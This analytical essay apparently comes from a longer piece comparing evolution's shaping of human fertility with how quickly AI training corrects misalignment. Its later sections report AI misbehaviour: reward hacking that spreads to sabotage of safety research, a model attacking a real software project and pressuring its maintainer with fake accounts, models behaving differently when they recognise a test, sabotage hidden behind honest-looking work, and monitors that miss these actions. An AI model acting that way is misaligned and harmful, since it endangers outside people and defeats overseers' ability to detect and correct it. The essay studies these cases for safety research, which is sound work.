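TekhneMakre objects that the broad process contributed little to the design of people. Most of that design came from selection among genes within the human lineage, so that is the process to compare with training. If we define the goal as whatever happens to last, no lasting outcome can count as a failure.

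### Was fitness ever a target?

Kaj Sotala, whom dynomight cites for a partly opposing view, questions the first step of the argument. If a breeder lets only the palest moths mate, genes for pale wings will have high fitness, but the breeder is selecting for paleness. Fitness only measures how strong that selection is. Natural selection similarly favours particular traits at particular times. In people it favoured an interest in sex, children, status and many other things. Most people still pursue all of them, so Sotala sees no dramatic break with the past.

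He draws an encouraging conclusion for AI. The traits that natural selection favours keep changing, whereas developers can train a system towards the same target throughout, so the system might keep to that target more reliably than people have kept to any target.

dynomight disagrees about the target. Genes that help someone make attractive people laugh won't spread if that person never reproduces, so reproduction is what counts. But the essay also asks how strongly people still pursue seven needs that psychologists have linked to reproduction. It gives status 10 out of 10, parenting 7, and friends and family 6, with an average of 8.2 for all seven. dynomight admits to making up the numbers. Eli Tyre also singles out status, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*.

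Successes like these are easy to find when the target is chosen afterwards. People are very good at spending hours on short videos, as dynomight points out, but nobody would call that successful alignment. Status is a fairer example because it probably did help our ancestors reproduce. But it also illustrates the original worry, because someone who puts off having children to win a promotion is pursuing status as keenly as any ancestor did, with a different effect on fitness.

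A constant target doesn't remove that worry either. Before reliable contraception, selection couldn't easily distinguish a strong sex drive from a strong wish for descendants, because both could lead to the same number of children. Training likewise can't easily distinguish between two goals that always earn an AI the same score.

In the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre concluded that evolution doesn't have goals as an agent does, and that people therefore can't literally be misaligned with it. Cannell disagreed because he thinks evolution clearly optimises for fitness. TekhneMakre holds that the argument still works when reworded to say that a process can select very strongly for one thing and produce a mind that tries to achieve another.

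### Is low fertility only a lag?

In a comment on Soares's post, Shoshannah Tekofsky argues that people look bad at spreading their genes only because their environment has changed so fast. Sex drive used to be a good proxy for having children, and birth control made it a poor one. She expects that within a few generations everyone alive will descend from people who wanted children regardless of their sex drive, and she describes humans as currently being "retrained". Cannell likewise expects genes for consciously pursuing fitness to spread if people's other motives stop producing enough children.

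Their opponents concede much of the argument. A commenter called tailcalled expects that people will eventually pursue fitness directly, and TekhneMakre thinks selection may already be moving them in that direction.

"A few generations" is too optimistic. In the earlier illustration based on twins, if the same genes stay favoured, the number of children people want rises by 0.08 per generation, or 0.4 after five generations. Cultural change can cancel a gain of that size in a decade. It is also unclear whether selection would produce a wish for genetic fitness.

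### A restored goal or new proxies

The genetic variants that selection has recently favoured are linked to early births and less schooling. In strict religious groups, selection may also favour variants that make people comfortable with conformity. A woman who marries at 20 and has four children spreads her genes whether or not she cares about them. Another commenter on Cannell's post suggests that men who forget to use condoms may be leaving more descendants. Forgetfulness would then increase fitness without making men want to spread their genes.

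A stronger wish for children would be closer to what Tekofsky has in mind, but it is still a proxy for wanting *genetic* descendants, since people can love an adopted child as much as a biological one. Selection can favour a wish for genetic descendants over a wish for children only where the two wishes lead to different numbers of descendants.

Sperm donation is one such situation, but so few men donate that selection for any genes favouring it is weak across the population. Dynomight calls this pressure "astronomical", which is true for the man with 1,000 children. Suppose one man in 10,000 is a donor and has 100 times as many children as the average man. A variant that doubles a man's chance of becoming a donor raises the average fitness of male carriers by about 1 per cent. It does nothing in women, so its overall advantage is about 0.5 per cent. The variant would need about 450 generations,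 or more than 13,000 years, to rise from 10 to 50 per cent of the population. Even then, its carriers might donate simply because they enjoy winning a competition, which Yudkowsky and Soares suspect is the motive of some people who try to have as many offspring as possible.

Simple changes to existing motives also seem more likely than a new, abstract goal. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from If Anyone Builds It, that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, much of it repetitive. Selection therefore tends to favour shortcuts. In their example, genes that make someone a real friend are a simple way to make that person look like one. A variant that makes babies more appealing could work through feelings people already have, whereas a variant for caring about DNA would have to influence how people feel about an idea they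 learn at school.

Quintin Pope, another commenter on Soares's post, argues that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could never favour people who valued it. People can't easily learn to value it from experience either, because its effects take generations to appear. James Payor replies that our ancestors did have related ideas, such as having many descendants or a powerful family, and that he still cares about some of these. Cannell cites the command to "be fruitful and multiply" and the nobility's concern with bloodlines. If selection does restore anything like the original goal, it would more plausibly make people care about their family lines than about their genes.

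Rapid social change might give an advantage to a general goal, such as having as many descendants as possible. A woman with that goal might have married young in 1955. Today she might freeze her eggs or pay surrogates, and her great-granddaughter could use some method that doesn't exist yet. Genetic variants that encourage people to marry young may lose their advantage when customs change, but a flexible wish for descendants would still be useful. Over enough changes, that wish could be the only motive that selection consistently favoured.

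This is the best case for a restored goal, but it requires people to differ genetically in how much they want descendants. Twin studies have found genetic influence on how many children people want. They haven't tested whether people who want children for the sake of their genes pass on that attitude.

### Does a later correction change the minds already made?

Selection doesn't change anyone's goals during their lifetime. In the earlier illustration of people who resist a small-family lifestyle, average family size recovers because the resisters' descendants become more numerous, not because anyone changes their mind.

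For this reason, tailcalled argues that a future majority of fitness-seekers wouldn't make people fitness-seekers now. Thomas Kwa adds that an AI might undergo no further selection once it is more capable than people. So even if the lag reply is right about the year 2500, it doesn't show that the first people to encounter contraception had the goal that selection favoured.

Tekofsky's best answer is that it is unfair to judge a process before it has finished. If developers kept training an AI after it encountered new situations, they could correct errors that the original training had missed. But safety would then depend on the correction continuing. People who use contraception can't stop others from having large families, so selection continues, but an AI with the wrong goal might be able to stop its developers from retraining it.

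### Could people stop the correction?

Another commenter on Cannell's post suggests that people who change faster than selection can act may be able to oppose it. Choosing embryos is one way they could do so. Some parents already choose their children's genes, and dynomight counts this as evidence that evolution succeeded, because the parents are using a new technology to have children who are more likely to thrive.

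But the genes that parents prefer need not be the ones that natural selection favours. Embryos from the same couple vary in a polygenic score about 0.7 times as much as unrelated people do. If a couple picks the highest-scoring of five embryos, their child will score about 0.8 standard deviations above what they would otherwise expect. Natural selection in Britain, Iceland and the United States lowered the polygenic score for education by about 0.03 standard deviations per generation. If only 4 per cent of children came from embryos chosen this way for their education score, that would cancel the decline.

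Selection on the wish for children would be harder to stop, because parents would have to choose embryos less likely to grow into adults who want families, and few have any reason to do that. Parents who care about having descendants might do the opposite and speed up the correction.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a more radical change, a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The person stays healthy for much longer, with the same personality and no harmful side effects. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be delighted for their children to have it, and that nearly everyone would accept it once it was cheap and reliable. People would still love their children and raise families, but human genes would almost disappear.

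The example is a problem for the lag reply because a stronger wish for children wouldn't preserve the genes, and might even make parents more eager for the treatment. Selection could strengthen that wish for centuries, and a new technology could then separate it from genetic fitness, as contraception did with sex.

Some people would refuse the treatment. If 99 per cent accepted, the other 1 per cent would carry all the remaining human DNA, and any variants that had led them to refuse would suddenly be much more common in the gene pool. Those variants would have been very successful by TekhneMakre's measure. Human genes as a whole would have lost 99 per cent of their copies, but their score on Cannell's measure would still be above 100, so humans would still count as a success compared with a typical great ape.

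The example is evidence about people's motives only to the extent that its prediction is right. Many people might feel more strongly about their DNA than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, particularly if the treatment cut a biological link with their parents. Nobody knows whether the technology is feasible or how soon it could arrive. But people already have children with donated eggs and sperm, so genetic parenthood isn't essential to everyone who wants a family.

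### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could find out whether the wish for descendants is heritable, whether people who have it leave more of them, and whether the same genetic variants stay favoured in the next generation. AI researchers can also test Pope's claim that training differs crucially from evolution. Evolution shapes the brain's learning process, and each person then forms values during life, whereas training acts directly on an AI's thinking. AI systems also learn about human values during training, before their own goals are fixed. Payor doubts that this helps, because training still rewards whatever improves the score, however the system achieves it.

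Yudkowsky and Soares agree that evolution and training are very different, but think the differences make kind AI less likely. A trained system can store a vast number of separate patterns of behaviour, so it can learn to imitate friendliness without becoming friendly.

Even if the writers agreed on the facts about fertility, they would still have other disagreements, because they use the human case to support different claims. The modest claim is that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a mind that wants it. One example is enough to establish this, and humans are one. Neither the growth of the species nor a later rise in birth rates would refute it, and Tekofsky assumes in reply that the proxies did diverge from fitness for a time.

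Soares also makes the stronger claim that the future would go badly if an AI cared about goodness only as much as people care about genetic fitness. Whether the human case is discouraging depends on what we treat as the equivalent of the developers' intentions. It is discouraging if the equivalent is spreading DNA, since most people would give that up for something they liked better. It is more encouraging if the equivalent is loving and raising children, which most people still want to do after two generations of reliable contraception. But many now have fewer children than their grandparents did, or none, because they want other things as well. An AI that still cared about people but cared more about something else could make the same kind of trade.

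## Comparing the speed of correction in evolution and in AI training

Natural selection needs many generations to change what people want, while developers can retrain an AI system in weeks. If people's motives differ from genetic fitness mainly because selection is slow, the human case may be a poor guide to systems that developers can correct quickly.

### A ratio of two speeds

A fast correction can still fail if new problems appear faster. The comparison that matters is therefore

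correction ratio = divergence removed per year / new divergence per year

Divergence is the gap between what an agent does and what the optimiser (selection or training) rewards. New divergence appears when the environment changes or the agent gains new abilities. The gap closes if correction is faster than new divergence, but if correction is slower, the gap widens even though correction never stops.

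For fertility, the number of children measures the gap only roughly, because fitness is relative. World fertility fell from about 5 children per woman in the 1960s to 2.2 in 2024, a drop of 1.4 per 30-year generation. If selection raised fertility by 0.3 children per generation over that time, using Collins and Page's figure, the environment must have lowered it by 1.7. The ratio of selection's effect to the environment's is then 0.3 / 1.7, or 0.18.

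| Estimate of selection | Children added per generation | Correction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Collins and Page's equation | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Heritability of 0.2, with genes' effects changing between generations | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Selection against the Icelandic education score alone | 0.014 | 0.01 |

For developed countries between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, Collins and Page's rate gives a ratio of 0.32, still far below 1. The ratio would rise above 1 if the environment stopped pushing births down, however slow selection was. Similarly, retraining an AI every month would not be enough if the new problems each month were larger than those the last round of training had removed.

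### Two ways to match evolution with training

A trained model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. At each training step, a computer works out how a small change in every weight would affect the model's score, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. The rule resembles the breeder's equation. With the trait measured in standard deviations, the two are

change in a trait = h² × selection gradient

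change in a weight = η × gradient of the score

Evolution and AI training both multiply a slope by a number that determines how far to move. In evolution that number is heritability, and in training it is the learning rate, η, which developers choose. A training step takes seconds or minutes, whereas a human generation takes 30 years.

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that a training run corresponds to what one person learns in a lifetime. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities, after which the methods for keeping it aligned no longer work.) Pope rejects the comparison usually made in the argument from evolution, which treats a training step as the counterpart of a generation.

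| Evolution | Usual analogy | Pope's account |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Weights | Design of the model and its training process |
| One generation | One training step | One whole training run |
| Learning during a lifetime | What a model works out while doing a task | Training |
| Natural selection | Training | Developers' changes between one run and the next |

Pope's argument depends on how much more learning happens within a lifetime than between generations. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection makes one. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when people died. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of it, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

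Modern people learned what to want in their own surroundings, from signals such as pleasure and pain that do not refer to genetic fitness, so they are not Stone Age people in a new place. Pope therefore compares our ancestors and us to two separate training runs on different data. To repeat what evolution did, developers would have to build a learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that shaped it, and never intervene.

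This is a good objection to treating the whole fall in birth rates as a trained system failing in new conditions. An Estonian graduate born in 1977 grew up with different schools, jobs and expectations from her grandmother's. But some of the fall happened because people changed their behaviour within their lifetimes. For example, if the contraceptive pill explains why Hutterite wives began having fewer children after 30, these women changed their behaviour when they gained a new option, which is much closer to the case that worries AI researchers.

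If each generation of people is a new training run, as in Pope's account, its values depend heavily on what it learns from. Developers also train new models on new data with new methods, so success with one doesn't guarantee success with the next.

### Why developers can correct faster

If people learn in childhood to prefer a career to a family, selection can act only later, through how many children they have. Developers can watch a model during training and remove a task that rewards cheating, add examples of the behaviour they want, or change the reward itself. They can then replace the old model for all its users at once.

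In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and they can select for docility even though it might be useless in the wild. AI developers have even more control. They can partly predict what a change will do, and they can redesign a system from scratch. They can also copy an improvement from a competitor's model, whereas a useful gene in one family can't simply be copied into another.

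But retraining is only part of the time a correction takes:

correction time = time to notice + time to find the cause + time to retrain

AI developers can take months to notice a problem with a model's behavior. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The company found three of them in July after searching about 141,000 records of model activity. It found the fourth, which dated from January, in August. By then Anthropic had built Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which were also among the models involved. A wider search of 481 million records found no other case as serious.

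If noticing a problem takes 30 weeks and retraining takes four, halving the retraining time shortens the whole correction by only 6 per cent. Anthropic also looked for the cause of the distorted reasoning behind the worst incident and did not find a single one.

### Training corrects what it scores

Selection has one advantage over training because it depends on how many descendants people actually leave, which can't be faked. Developers want a system that behaves well in every situation, including ones they haven't thought of, but they can only reward behaviour that looks good to the person or program grading it. A model can therefore learn to get high marks without doing what the developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

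Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training programme where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research.

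The researchers then tried to correct the misbehaviour with ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers in conversations. The model behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with software tools. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour.

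The researchers chose tasks that were open to cheating and supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen by accident. It does show that a correction can succeed in one setting and fail in another. It isn't clear that more of the same conversational training would have fixed the failure.

An incident in July 2026 raised the same problem outside a planned experiment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5 on exercises in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and the model's usual security safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case,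 described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's notes on its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue, and in others they asked it about the situation.

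After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said real people would suffer.

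The size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in three models instead of six. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this. The 2025 experiment makes their explanation more plausible because its researchers knew what the training had covered.

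### Did later training fix the problem?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The table lists each company's models in order of release, earliest first.

| Developer | Model | Runs | Attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
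| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |

The OpenAI results are a reason not to assume that each new model corrects the last. The reasons models gave for holding back may explain them. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, while the other models mostly did so because an attack would be harmful or against the rules. If a model holds back mostly because of obstacles, a more capable successor can overcome more of them, so it attacks more often even if its motives haven't changed.

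The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning correctly described the results it saw as fabricated. The model might have acted differently on the real internet. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the institute tested the model before its public release, so the result came early enough for OpenAI to act on it.

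The Anthropic results look like a rapid correction. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, and within months its successors had almost stopped attacking in these tests. Some of the training changes may have been made before anyone knew about the July incident, so the fall doesn't measure how quickly the company responded to it. A more serious problem is that the newer models were much more likely to raise the possibility that the exercise was a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs.

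Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects such a test, and otherwise attacks at a rate a. If it suspects a test in a share s of runs, then

observed attack rate = a × (1 − s)

For Mythos 5, if the observed rate is 60 per cent and s is 0.02, then a is about 61 per cent. If Opus 5 had the same underlying tendency, it would have to suspect a test in about 98 per cent of runs to bring the observed rate down to 1 per cent. If it suspected a test in 80 per cent of runs, suspicion alone would bring the rate down to 12 per cent, and better alignment or something else would have to explain the rest of the drop.

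Researchers can't read s directly from the models' written reasoning, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the fall to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed. Responses to signs of a test and improved training could both explain part of the fall.

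A test can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that thinks the people in it are simulated may attack when it would otherwise hold back. In Anthropic's own replication of an earlier incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

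The newer models behave better in both sets of tests, but for the same two models one set gives a rate of about 30 per cent and the other, the British set, gives 1 per cent or less. The tests were different, so the figures need not match. Still, a developer who had only the British results might conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

The best evidence that training itself helped comes from another Anthropic experiment. The company trained a model with more exercises designed to teach good behaviour, and distorted reasoning became less common on a test that the training had not included. This links a change in training to a change in the model, which comparing finished models can't do. But the test measured reasoning rather than attacks, and the company says only that the added exercises may explain some of the improvement.

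### When correction teaches something else

Test awareness could also be a new proxy. If training rewards a model for behaving well in exercises it can recognise, it may strengthen the habit of recognising exercises along with good behaviour. Training rewards both equally, just as natural selection once favoured a strong sex drive as much as a strong wish for descendants. More rounds of such training would strengthen the habit of recognising exercises faster.

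Nobody has shown that this happened to the newer Claude models. They may recognise tests more often simply because they are more capable. In that case, better-disguised tests could still measure whether training has worked, but if training itself rewards recognising tests, developers also need to change what they train on.

Correction also depends on developers being able to see what a model is doing. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents tried to hide their actions or avoid oversight. But one type of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the targets were simulated. The company's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

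Sabotage that looks like honest work is a harder problem. In separate tests, UK AISI placed models partway through tasks in which the earlier record already included reasoning about sabotage. In 65 per cent of the runs where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match how it presented the work, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two other Claude models. Training that scores only the finished work would reward such a model for looking harmless. The institute warns that the models' awareness of being tested may also affect these results.

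### When AI would differ from the fertility case

The comparison with fertility is weakest where mistakes are frequent, visible and easy to undo, because continued training can correct them. If a programming assistant often claims to have fixed a fault when it hasn't, developers can check the code, retrain the model on many kinds of task and withdraw the old version. This might take months after they notice the problem, but the assistant's circumstances would change little in that time, so the correction ratio could easily be above 1.

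The ratio falls if abilities start to grow faster than developers can test them. Pope expects alignment methods to keep working in most cases, but says this could happen if AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, or if they seek out and refine their own training data. Pope considers the second riskier because feedback loops might carry a system's values away from human ones. AI could also speed up safety research, so the effect on the ratio would depend on which kind of work sped up more.

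Correction can also stop altogether once a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can't retrain the copies that other people run. Boudry and Friederich think the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they reproduced and competed without human supervision. Selection would then favour systems that were good at surviving and copying themselves. Continued selection in humans at least pushes behaviour back towards what it originally rewarded, but in feral AI systems it would push behaviour away from what the developers wanted, and more quickly if the systems reproduced faster.

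Even a high ratio describes only an average over time. Low birth rates reduce a population gradually, so a correction that arrives two centuries late can still act on billions of people. A capable AI system might do permanent damage soon after gaining a new ability, before anyone had noticed a problem to correct. Developers need the right behaviour to be in place before such failures, because even retraining within weeks would come too late.
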